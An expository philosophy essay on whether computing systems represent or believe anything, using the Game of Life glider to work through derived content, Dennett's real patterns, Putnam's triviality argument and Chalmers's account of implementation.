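# Judging whether a computing system represents or believes anything, and how far the answer depends on the observer

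## The question and the terms it needs

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a town. A belief is the state of taking something to be so. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the modern argument about them to Franz Brentano, who held in the nineteenth century that being *about* something is the mark of the mental and that no physical thing has it. Computers make that position harder to defend, because they are physical things that store and predict patterns, and the people who work with them say that a computer thinks a file is missing or knows that the printer is off. Some of this talk is shorthand and some of it may be literally true. It is hard to tell the two apart, partly because people design, label and read the machine, so a meaning that seems to be in the hardware may exist only for them.

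The Game of Life (Life for short), which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, includes a pattern called a *glider*. Its five lit squares move diagonally across a computer screen, changing shape and returning to the same shape every four steps. What, if anything, represents the glider? The lit squares might, or some bits in the computer's memory might, or nothing might until a person looks at the screen.

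### Life and the glider

Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that all follow one local rule. Each cell is on or off. Time runs in steps, or generations, and all the cells update at once. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and on the eight cells that touch it. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* sets it out, has three parts:

- Birth: an off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.
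- Survival: an on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on.
- Death: an on cell turns off if fewer than two, or more than three, of its neighbours are on.

An off cell without exactly three on neighbours stays off. Here is a glider under that rule, in a window that does not move:

```
gen. 0     gen. 1     gen. 2     gen. 3     gen. 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
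. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In generation 0, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the bottom row each have only one on neighbour, so both turn off. Two off cells have exactly three on neighbours, the one directly above that left end and the one directly below the middle of the row, so both turn on. The other three on cells stay on. Every later step also turns two cells off and two on, so the count stays at five. Generation 2 is the original shape mirrored across the diagonal, and generation 4 is the original shape again, one cell down and one to the right.

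Nothing on the grid has moved, since cells stay where they are. No cell stays on through the whole cycle, and by generation 8 the glider occupies five cells, none of which it occupied at the start. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook chapter, compares patterns of this kind first to constellations, which people see because they are good at seeing patterns, and then to hurricanes, which are only patterns of air flow but still get personal names. The rule has no term for gliders and covers only one cell and its eight neighbours.

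### Four systems

Four small systems, all built around Life, differ in what they do with a glider.

The *Display* is a grid or screen on which a glider appears. A signal turns the squares on and off, and no part of the screen responds to the shape the squares form.

The *Simulator* is a computer that stores the grid as bits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and applies the Life rule. For each cell, it counts the 1s among the eight neighbours and writes the new bit into a separate copy of the grid. When it starts from generation 0, a glider moves across the grid in its memory, although the program contains no code specific to gliders.

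The *Detector* is a program that searches the grid for gliders. A simple version compares every three-by-three patch with the sixteen forms a glider can take (four phases in each of four directions of travel) and sets a one-bit flag to 1 when it finds a match. Another part of the program acts on the flag, for example by halting the run.

The *Life robot* is a computer that consists of Life cells. Such a thing is possible in principle because Life can compute whatever a universal Turing machine can. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the proof shows that Life patterns can store data, transmit it and carry out the basic logical operations, and Paul Rendell later built an actual Turing machine in Life. The robot itself comes from the computer scientist McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, who imagined Life computers with programs for studying their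 own world. Suppose that one of them stores a record that a glider is approaching from the upper left, and then puts an eater in its path. (An eater is a Life pattern that destroys a glider on contact and keeps its own form.)

### Vehicle, content and error

The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In the Detector, the natural candidate is the flag. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses the word for both actual and potential carriers of meaning, so we can call the Simulator's bits a vehicle without deciding whether they represent anything.

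The *content* is what the vehicle represents. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) uses the word for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation is about. The obvious proposal for the flag's content is *there is a glider on the grid*. Content of this kind determines when the vehicle is correct and when it is wrong. The vehicle does not have to look like what it represents. The flag, for example, is a single bit.

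A state *misrepresents* when its content is false of the case at hand. Theories of representation have to allow for this, and Martínez lists it among the widely agreed constraints. The simple Detector may misrepresent when a sixth cell is turned on in the generation 0 glider, directly below the middle of the bottom row. The three-by-three patch still matches, so the flag goes to 1. But the extra cell changes the neighbour counts, and the next generation is a U of seven cells instead of the glider's next phase. The flag is wrong if its content is that there is a glider, and a glider is a pattern that travels, but it is right if its content is only that five cells in a certain arrangement are on. Which content does the flag have?

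One answer is that the owner of the program decides. *Derived content* is content that a state has only because its makers or users assign it. Dennett and Haugeland's first example is a printed sentence about Napoleon. The ink is about him only because people use it in a language to communicate about him. The Display also has derived content. A lit square stands for an on cell because a programmer chose that convention, and a dark square would work as well if the programmer reversed the colours.

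The two philosophers' longer example is closer to the Detector. An American vending machine goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Occasionally a metal slug puts it into the same state, which counts as a mistake. Suppose the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 work equally well because they were struck on American quarter stock. Once its new owners have chosen it to detect balboas, that state is correct for a balboa and mistaken for a quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The sixth cell looks like the same kind of case, since a user who wants travelling patterns has caught an error but one who is counting shapes has not.

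Philosophers disagree about whether *all* content is like this. Shea gives the usual argument that it cannot be. A word plausibly gets its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it, but thoughts cannot get theirs from further thoughts without a regress, so some representations must have a meaning that no outside interpreter supplies. Dennett, in the article with Haugeland, denies that any representations are special in this way. On his view, a remembered shopping list has exactly the same status as one on paper. He still needs a reply to the regress. In the Panama case, he determines the machine's content by asking what it was selected to do. If selection can determine content without a thinker doing the selecting, the regress may end there.

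### What depends on an observer

Derived content is one example of an *observer-relative* feature, which is true of a thing only given how some observer uses or interprets it. The term comes from the philosopher Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*. A stone, for example, is a paperweight only because somebody treats it as one. Searle's rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. The Display's glowing squares could in principle exist in such a world, but they could not mean "on" there.

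Observer-relative claims need not be arbitrary or a matter of taste. Searle's standard example is money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people accept it as money, but anyone who denies that the bill is worth five dollars is mistaken. Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective", one about how a feature exists and the other about how people can settle a judgement. The claims that the moon is beautiful tonight and that earthquakes are bad for property values are both observer-relative, but only the first depends on taste. Observers' attitudes are ordinary facts about them, which people can investigate like any others. So a viewer who takes the Display's dark squares for cells that are on has misread it, and can find this out by asking the programmer or by trying the Life rule on both readings.

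Anyone who calls a content observer-relative must therefore still say which observers it depends on and what they do with the thing that carries it. Searle extends the label to computation itself, which would make even the Simulator's arithmetic observer-relative.

### Belief, and three claims to keep apart

Philosophers usually use *belief* in a broader sense than the everyday word suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude of taking something to be the case. This requires no reflection. Most people, for example, believe that they have heads without thinking about it. A belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Attitudes*). Many philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and define belief by its causal role, which the Open Encyclopedia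 of Cognitive Science divides into what typically produces a belief, what actions it typically leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states.

The Life robot's record of the approaching glider is at least a candidate. Incoming signals produce the record, and it leads the robot to place an eater. It might also combine with other records, such as one that a glider would wreck part of the robot's memory or one that another eater is already in the way. The Detector's flag also has an input and an output, but there is hardly anything between them.

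With these terms in hand, three claims about a glider come apart:

1. A glider occurs in the system.
2. A state of the system represents a glider.
3. The system believes that there is a glider.

People move from the first claim to the third without noticing, but the steps between them do not follow. A glider occurs on the Display, but nothing in the Display represents it, whatever the people watching may take it to stand for. In the sixth-cell case, the second claim can be true while the first is false, because the flag may represent a glider when there is none. Computers in Life can use streams of gliders as signals, where a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0, so gliders may occur all over the Life robot's circuits while it is working on a sum. A glider in one of those streams is a vehicle, and its content, if it has any, need not have anything to do with gliders.

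The gap between the second claim and the third also appears in people. Shea describes someone walking down a busy street whose mind, without conscious thought, tracks the path and the movement of other pedestrians and adjusts each step. He treats the states involved as representations but sets belief aside as a harder case.

### Stating the claim

The first step in any judgement is to name the system, the vehicle, the proposed content and whoever or whatever reads the vehicle. The reader is easy to leave out, but an example from Martínez illustrates why it should be included. The rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, and a passer-by can count them, but nothing in the tree reads them. Some philosophers argue that a representation is always *for* something or someone, and on that view the rings represent nothing to the tree. The Display is in the same position as the tree, whereas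 the Detector has a halting routine that reads the flag.

Specifying the vehicle and the content separately also reveals two possible mistakes. Someone may be wrong that the flag represents anything, or right about that but wrong about what it represents. Martínez distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what a given representation is about.

Take the sentence "the computer knows there is a glider". It could mean any of these:

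| System | Vehicle | Proposed content | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | five lit squares | these five cells are on | a person at the screen |
| Simulator | five 1s in the stored grid | these five cells are on | the routine that applies the rule |
| Detector | the flag | there is a glider on the grid | the routine that halts the run |
| Life robot | a stored record | a glider is approaching from the upper left | the routine that places eaters |

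Two people who argue over the original sentence may be defending different rows, and each could be right. The rows themselves are still not precise enough. If the Detector's flag stays at 1 after the glider has broken up, it is false as a report that there is a glider now but true as a report that there has been one, so the content must include a time. The Simulator's row leaves open whether its bits are a record of some other grid or the only grid there is. If they are a record, they can be wrong about that other grid. If they are the only grid, it is hard to see what they could be wrong about. "Represents" is a safer verb to start with than "knows", because nobody can know something false.

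A claim in this form can be tested. The first test is whether there is a pattern to interpret. The second is whether the proposed interpretation would fit any system at all, which raises Searle's doubt about computation. The next two are whether anything uses the state and whether the state can be wrong. The last is whether the state amounts to a belief.

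## Checking that there is a pattern to interpret

People see faces in clouds, so a viewer seeing a glider on the Display does not settle whether one is there. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test that compares the lengths of descriptions and does not rely on anyone's eyesight. Any grid of black and white dots can be described by a *bit map*, which lists the dots one by one, using one bit for each. The grid, or any other data, contains a real pattern if some description shorter than the bit map would let a receiver rebuild the data exactly, whether or not anyone has found that description. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it.

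### The bar code

Dennett's example is a set of six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, his program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. He calls this pattern *bar code*. The program also adds noise, very little in one frame and so much in another that nobody can see the squares.

The bit map of any frame takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions, meaning the dots with the wrong colour. Suppose that each dot has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong. The ideal cost of listing the exceptions is then 900·H(*p*) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy:

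H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Ideal cost of the exceptions | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 bits | 827 bits |
| 10% | 422 bits | 478 bits |
| 25% | 730 bits | 170 bits |
| 50% | 900 bits | none |

Describing the bars adds a small, fixed length to the description, which varies with the coding language. At 25% noise, the full description is still shorter than a dot-by-dot listing. At 50%, the pattern is gone because a dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

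These are ideal lengths, and an obvious method can do much worse. Identifying one dot in 900 takes ten bits. With 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong, so listing them takes about 90 bits, which is close to the ideal. With 10% noise, the list takes about 900 bits, no fewer than recording every dot separately. Someone who knew only this method would conclude that the bars had disappeared, even though a better code could describe the exceptions in less than half as many bits. This is why Dennett's criterion requires only that a shorter description exist.

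Dennett requires a naming system to work for every possible frame, so sender and receiver can't pass the test by agreeing to call one noisy frame "F" and sending that single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names end up as long as the bit map. The test is also hard to pass by luck. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

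### Where the observer comes in

Observers differ in which patterns they can notice. If someone cut the 900 bits of a noisy frame into groups of four and wrote each group as a hexadecimal digit, hardly anyone would spot the bars, because stripes of ten do not line up with groups of four. The data and their regularity would be unchanged. An observer's knowledge also affects which patterns they notice. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Dennett also imagines a chess-playing computer made of Life cells, which would look like a hazy glow to anyone who had not guessed what it was.

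Observers also differ in which errors they tolerate. Someone who wants an exact copy of a frame needs every exception listed. Someone who cares only that the frame is bar code with 25% noise will count two frames as the same pattern even if different dots are wrong. A copy editor wants the noise removed. Dennett does not regard these as disagreements, and thinks two people could both make money by betting on different patterns in the same dots. However, whether a shorter description exists does not depend on the observer.

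Finding a short description proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one proves little, because no general procedure finds the shortest description of arbitrary data. For example, the noise in Dennett's noisiest frame came from a pseudo-random number generator, which, as he points out in a footnote, is itself a short program. Anyone who knew the program and its starting value could specify the frame in far fewer than 900 bits, so by his own criterion the frame has a real pattern, even though nobody could tell by looking at it. The last row of the table therefore holds only for truly random noise.

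McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks the criterion fails for a different reason. Any data set is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. A noisy frame is bar code plus some exceptions, but it is also a picture of a glider plus other exceptions. The bar code description compresses the frame better, but McAllister replies that this depends on the noise, which has nothing to do with whether a real cause produced the pattern. If the other causes change, the same cause can leave the same pattern in data that now compress better using a different pattern. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

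This is a good argument against using compression to find causes, because the same printing program produced all six frames, yet in the noisiest one using the bars does not shorten the description. But the claim that a glider occurs on the Display is more modest. It concerns a regularity in these data, and an observer can't choose just any pattern to describe them. The picture of a glider disagrees with about half the dots in the frame, so listing the exceptions alone takes nearly 900 bits.

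### The glider's description

Suppose a single glider starts near the top left corner of a 30-by-30 window, again 900 cells, and Life runs for 100 generations. The glider travels 25 cells along the diagonal and just fits in the window. A bit map of the whole run takes 90,000 bits. A description in terms of gliders needs four bits to specify which of the sixteen forms the glider starts in, ten bits for its starting position, and a fixed rule for how gliders move.

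Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, writes the recipe as four rules, one for each phase. Each rule gives the next three-by-three shape and the place to write it. Starting from generation 0 in the drawing above, the block moves down one cell, stays in place, moves right one cell, and stays in place again. Then the cycle repeats.

Compression alone is too easy a test for Life, though. The Life rule is deterministic, so the rule and the starting grid together specify any run on a closed grid, even one that looks chaotic. For the 100 generations above, this cuts 90,000 bits to 900 plus the length of the rule. Steinhart therefore requires a program that does not use the Life rule. His four rules for the glider qualify because they never count neighbours. The *r-pentomino*, another arrangement of five cells that are on, explodes into disorder, and he holds that only running Life can generate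 the explosion. He therefore counts the glider as a thing, but not the explosion. A failed search for another program could not prove his claim about the r-pentomino, but the case for the glider does not depend on that claim.

### Groupings that predict

Anyone who knows a glider's phase and position can work out the next phase and position without looking at individual cells. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint uses this kind of prediction to test levels of description. A *digital abstraction layer* groups a system's detailed (low-level) states into high-level states, so that the current high-level state is enough to predict the next one. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell have a huge number of possible arrangements, which engineers sort into "high" and "low". Anyone who knows which memory cells are high can predict what the computer will do next.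 The Simulator's 1s and 0s are high-level states of this kind.

Flint's example from Life is a pattern that itself runs Life. Each of its large cells consists of many thousands of ordinary cells, and machinery built from gliders and other patterns carries signals between the large cells. If we group the arrangements of ordinary cells by which large cells are on, we can predict the next group from the current one, because the large cells also follow the Life rule.

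If we instead sort the grids by whether each row has an odd or an even number of on cells, the prediction fails. Flint gives no example, but a small one shows why. Suppose one grid has a single on cell, and another has three on cells side by side in the same row. In both grids that row is odd and the others are even, so they belong to the same group. In the next generation the single cell dies, leaving every row even, while the three cells become a vertical bar, which makes three rows odd. The grids are now in different groups, so a grid's group isn't enough to predict which group it will be in next.

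A lone glider passes the test only if nothing runs into it. Suppose we group together all the grids with a glider in a given phase at a given place, whatever is happening elsewhere. In some of those grids, something is about to hit the glider, so knowing that a grid belongs to the group isn't enough to predict the glider's next phase and place. Dennett makes the same point about all talk of gliders and eaters, which needs a clause such as "provided nothing encroaches", while the Life rule has no exceptions.

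Two groupings pass trivially. If all the states are in one group, the next group is always certain. Giving every state its own group lets the Life rule predict perfectly, but the grouping adds nothing. A useful grouping therefore has to ignore a lot of detail and still predict something that varies. The glider's grouping ignores the distant cells and predicts the glider's position, which changes.

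Flint hoped to get a definition of knowledge out of such groupings, using the *mutual information* between the high-level states in some region and the low-level state of the whole system. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A commenter on the essay saw a problem. The low-level state S fixes the group G, so someone who knows S has no uncertainty left about G:

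I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S) = H(G)

Here H(G) is the entropy of the groups, and H(G|S), the uncertainty about G that remains given S, is zero. The mutual information between a system's high-level state and its own low-level state therefore always equals the full entropy of the high-level state, whatever the grouping. Even the odd-or-even grouping scores thirty bits on a thirty-row grid with every cell set by a coin toss. Flint accepted the objection, which counts against the definition of knowledge but does not affect the prediction test.

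### Whether gliders exist or are only seen

Observers of the Game of Life can agree on which cells are on and still dispute whether there is also a glider. The viewer certainly contributes part of what they see, because flashing pixels are a standard case of what psychologists call apparent motion. Dennett acknowledges this but asks whether the moving patterns might still be real.

Dennett calls his own position mild realism. He developed it for beliefs, and leads up to it with gliders as a simpler case. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are also abstract but so useful for prediction that people are right to take them seriously. He contrasts this with the view he attributes to the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Rorty might say that explaining people by their beliefs seems to work because those who do it encourage one another.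 Dennett replies that this would put it on a level with astrology, where people also see elaborate patterns but have only ever got rich by selling them to others, not by betting on them.

The view that the pattern is only in the beholder looks weak for gliders. An undisturbed glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so someone who believes in gliders can predict that it will be ten cells further along the diagonal after 40 generations. Someone who does not can apply the Life rule to the 900-cell window, which takes 36,000 cell updates, and will get the same five live cells. Believers encouraging one another has no effect on the result. A sceptic could still say that the cells and the rule fully determine what happens and that "glider" is only shorthand.

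If it is shorthand, it should be possible to say exactly what for. Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, tries to do this with set theory, without attacking or defending the glider's existence. He starts from points in space and time and goes through seven definitions:

1. A region with the glider's outline. This fails because the cells in it might be off.
2. Five on cells in that outline at one instant. But a glider lasts.
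3. A numbered sequence of such arrangements. Its order comes from the numbers, which are not part of the glider.
4. A chain of pairs that links each stage to the next. The stages could still be scattered across space and time.
5. A process, in which each stage comes immediately after the one before. Nothing yet makes one stage produce the next.
6. A "space-time worm", in which the Life rule turns each stage into the next. The r-pentomino's explosion is also one of these.
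7. A "machine", which is a worm whose stages go through the glider's cycle of four shapes.

The final definition doesn't mention a viewer, so whether a grid contains a glider in this sense depends only on which cells are on and when. Whether the resulting set describes a real thing is a separate question. In *The Existence of Software*, Steinhart argues that it does, and that gliders are physical objects with locations and causal powers.

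Wallace (2024), a philosopher of physics, gives a reason to care less about that further question in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. He regards light as a travelling pattern in the electromagnetic field, much as a glider is a travelling pattern in the cells. He has long argued that such a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. But he now finds it hard to say what the word "real" adds, since scientists who use a pattern do the same things whether or not they call it real. He emphasizes the mathematics instead. Whether part of a system follows its own higher-level law does not depend on convenience, although the choice to describe that part as an object partly does.

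This seems right for gliders. The four-phase cycle is a fact about Life, and a glider occurs on the Display whether people call it an object or a regularity in the cells, a choice that doesn't change any prediction.

But the Display could pass this test while doing very little internally. The screen does not apply the Life rule to its own squares, so the regularity comes from whatever sends the signal, which might be the Simulator or a recorded video of a glider. The video has the same short description and allows the same predictions. Neither compression nor prediction requires the squares to be about anything or any part of the system to use them, so passing the test leaves open whether anything there represents a glider.

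## Ruling out interpretations that would fit any system

Anyone who claims that the Simulator runs Life has to specify which of its physical states stand for which grids. A rule that does this is an *interpretation map*. The Simulator has a short map, in which each cell has its own place in memory and a 1 there means that the cell is on. But if people may choose any map they like, they can make the same claim about a rock. "Runs Life" would then be true of everything, so it wouldn't distinguish the Simulator from anything else. Arguments that reach this conclusion are called *triviality arguments*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that what a state represents depends partly on the procedure it belongs to, so anyone who finds procedures everywhere is likely to find too many representations as well.

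### Putnam's theorem

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known triviality argument in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with finitely many states and a rule for which state comes next. The Game of Life on a closed grid of 100 cells is one example, with 2¹⁰⁰ possible grids as its states. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Putnam's theorem that any ordinary open system goes through the steps of any automaton without inputs or outputs, for any number of steps and over any period that divides into that many parts. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

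The theorem depends on a standard for when a physical system runs an automaton. Putnam's standard is close to what philosophers call the simple mapping account, which requires only a map under which the system's physical states follow one another in the order specified by the automaton's rule. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes this account as attractive at first sight but widely rejected.

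Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof at length. It has four steps:

1. **No state recurs.** A *maximal state* is a system's complete physical condition in perfect detail. Putnam argues that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state twice, because it is always exposed to radiation and gravity from some natural clock.
2. **Divide the time.** Putnam divides the period from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. He groups all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute and calls the group s₁. The second minute gives s₂, and so on up to s₇. The groups cannot overlap, because no state recurs.
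3. **Choose an automaton.** His example alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. **Join the groups.** Physical state *a* is "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and physical state *b* is "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The map assigns *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock therefore goes through the sequence of states *abababa*. Putnam also wants to show that each state causes the next. He assumes that physical change is continuous, and argues that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could predict what the rock would do from its state and the outside influences on it.

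### A glider on a rock

The same method works for a glider. We put the generation 0 glider on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges join, so that every cell has eight neighbours. We then assign s₁ to the grid in generation 0, s₂ to the grid in generation 1, and so on up to s₇ and generation 6. The seven grids are all different, so we don't need to join any groups. According to the simple mapping account, the rock has run seven generations of Life.

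The glider came from whoever wrote the map. The map can be written as a list of grids, which takes 100 bits a generation, or 700 bits in all. The bit map of the run is the same length, so using the rock saves no bits. The rock also doesn't restrict which grids go on the list, because its seven minutes fit all 2⁷⁰⁰ possible sequences of seven grids equally well. Only 2¹⁰⁰ of those sequences obey the Life rule, because the first grid determines the other six. Whoever wrote the list had to pick one of these, and the rock would have been no different if they had picked a sequence in which the glider vanished at 12:03.

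The other way is to write down the first grid and the Life rule, with an instruction to apply the rule once for each minute that has passed. This map is much shorter, but the person using it has to run Life themselves, and the rock only helps them count the minutes.

The Simulator's map contains neither a list of grids nor the Life rule, so its user has to look at the memory to find out which cells are on. Leupold (2018), in *The Role of Observers in Computations*, argues that judging whether a process computes always takes some analysis by an observer, and asks in his subtitle how much computation that takes. The Simulator's user needs only one lookup per cell, while an observer of the rock has to do the whole computation.

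### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers is willing to grant that no state recurs, but he objects that Putnam's map covers only what the rock happened to do. To run an automaton in which A leads to B, a system must go from A to B however it came to be in A. He calls this kind of requirement a *strong conditional*, and the rock fails to meet it in two ways.

The rock's actual transitions are unreliable. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't include. Putnam's mathematician can predict the rock's behaviour over the next minute only if told about the outside influences during that minute, and Chalmers regards that information as illegitimate.

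The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the transitions that never occurred. Its run matches only what Chalmers calls a *trace* of the automaton, the states the automaton goes through on one occasion. Seven generations of a glider use six of Life's 2¹⁰⁰ transitions. The question of what the rock would have done with an extra cell turned on has no answer, because no state of the rock stands for that grid. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same point with a simpler case, arguing that to multiply, a system has to give the right product for all inputs, run after run, and that getting 9 from 3 times 3 once is not enough.

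Strong conditionals also show that the Simulator runs Life and a recorded video of a glider does not, even though a glider occurs in both. If someone changes a bit in the Simulator's memory, the next grid changes according to the Life rule, whereas lighting an extra square in one frame of the video leaves the next frame unchanged.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds to Chalmers by retreating to the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Some people might think a trace is enough for consciousness. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubts that blocking an idle connection could change what a system experiences. Whether or not a trace is enough for consciousness, it is not enough for running Life. A simulator with a broken birth rule will still correctly display an unchanging two-by-two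 block, because no cell is born in that pattern, but it can no longer run Life.

### A clock and a dial

Having made this objection, Chalmers shows that a system can meet it quite easily. It needs a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever it is set. Suppose that an automaton has four states, with A and B leading to each other, and C and D leading to each other. The map is then:

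| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial stays at 1, C and D never occur. But if someone had set it to 2, the system would have gone through CDCD, as the rule requires. All the strong conditionals hold, as long as the clock never runs out. The same construction works for every automaton without inputs, with more dial settings where necessary.

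A rock with a dial and a clock can even be mapped onto Life. Chalmers suggests using marks on the rock as the dial, and Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, suggests adding a wristwatch as the clock. Suppose we scratch a 10-by-10 grid on the rock, with a cross in each cell that is on, and strap a watch to the rock. We then map the rock onto Life by reading the scratches and applying the Life rule once for each minute since the watch started. This mapping covers all 2¹⁰⁰ starting grids and gets every transition right, even if a passing lorry shakes the rock. But the scratches never change, and the person reading the rock still has to run Life to work out each later grid.

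Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe anything interesting, because each of their states has only one possible successor. When an automaton has inputs, the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input. Sprevak warns that adding inputs helps only if inputs and outputs have to be of a particular physical kind, such as key presses and printed text for a word processor. If any physical event can count as an input or output, a thin outer layer of the rock can supply them, since that layer is also an open system and Putnam's method works on it.

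Even fixing the physical kind doesn't rule out every such interpretation. Chalmers compares two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If the simpler machine is given a dial and a record of all its inputs, each history of inputs puts it into a different physical state, and a map can assign to that state whatever stage the prime-tester would have reached. By this standard, the simpler machine is testing for primes. A Detector with a dial and a log of every grid it has read would likewise count as using every method of finding gliders that gives the same answers, so being told that it used a particular method wouldn't help anyone understand how it finds them.

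### Machines with many parts

Chalmers's remedy is to describe the machine's parts as well as its overall state. A *combinatorial-state automaton* has a list of substates, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and a rule for how each one depends on the previous list and any inputs. A system implements it only if each item on the list corresponds to a separate physical region and, for every combination of substates, the regions affect one another as the rule requires.

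Life fits this description naturally, with one substate for each cell. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, including itself, which have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of on and off. For 100 cells, that makes 51,200 strong conditionals. The Simulator satisfies them because its program counts every cell's neighbours in the same way, whatever states they are in.

The scratched rock does not meet this requirement. Each cell has its own region of the rock, but the scratches there never change, whereas the Life rule requires a cell to turn on or off in 228 of the 512 possible states of the cell and its eight neighbors. The map produced the right grids by also using scratches in other regions. To find out whether one cell is on in generation 6, someone using the map has to check scratches as far as six cells away in every direction.

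Without the rule about separate regions, the scratched rock would pass again. Someone could define "cell 1 is on" as any state of the whole rock that maps to a grid in which cell 1 is on, and do the same for the other 99 cells. But the rule may be too strict. Some computers use virtual memory, which stores a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it, so no region belongs to that value permanently. The Simulator has a mild version of this problem, since it writes each generation into a separate copy of the grid. Chalmers suggests either loosening the rule or treating such a machine as an implementation of a more complicated automaton that is mathematically related to the intended one. He leaves open how far the rule could be loosened without admitting the false cases again.

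The account is also slightly too permissive. If every region of a system records the previous state of all the regions, each region contains enough information for some map to assign it the right substate. No realistic system could do this for long, because the records grow too fast. With three regions they triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and with more regions they grow faster. Chalmers still thinks the definition should exclude such a system, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he does not work out how.

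Geiger and colleagues restate the demand for the right causal structure in terms of *interventions*, deliberate changes to a system. Let L be the physical system and H the computation that it supposedly runs. The map τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention *i* that the translation covers, they require:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

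For the Simulator, *i* might set one bit in memory to 1, and ω(*i*) would then turn on the corresponding cell. Setting the bit, running the program and reading the result must give the same grid as turning on the cell and applying the Life rule. For example, if someone adds the sixth cell below the generation 0 glider, both procedures should produce the same U of seven cells. But the equation does not restrict τ itself, and Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 result that every neural network implements every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

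### Other limits on the map

Philosophers have proposed several other limits. Each excludes the plain rock, so the useful comparison is between their mistakes on harder cases.

The demand for causal structure might exclude too much. Schweizer (2011), in *Multiple Realization and the Computational Mind*, describes someone who works through a Turing machine's steps with pencil and paper. This is a standard example of running a Turing machine, yet no drawing causes the next, because the person chooses to draw each one. He concludes that the right sequence of states is enough, however it comes about. But the drawings are causally connected through the person, because if one had contained a different symbol, someone following the instructions would have drawn a different next step. The example shows that a drawing need not act directly on the next, but it still meets the demand for strong conditionals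 if the person counts as part of the system.

Another proposal is to allow only natural groupings of physical states, since "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" looks contrived. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw the line between natural and unnatural precisely enough. Sprevak adds that ordinary computers need mixed groupings too, because electrical signals in many different components and places can count as the same state. A ban on mixed groupings would exclude the Simulator but not the scratched rock, because marks on a stone and the time on a watch are natural states. Naturalness is therefore a poor test, although a very odd grouping is a reason for suspicion.

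Limiting the length of the map works better, but how well depends on what is counted. Suppose the Simulator stores each cell's bit scrambled with a random key that flips some of the bits. The program unscrambles them before each update and scrambles them again afterwards. Anyone reading the memory needs the key, which adds 100 bits to the map. A strict limit might exclude this machine even though it runs Life as well as before. But the map needs those 100 bits only once, for any starting grid and any number of generations, whereas the rock's list adds 100 bits for every generation of every run. So the map's length has to be weighed against how much its user can learn from it.

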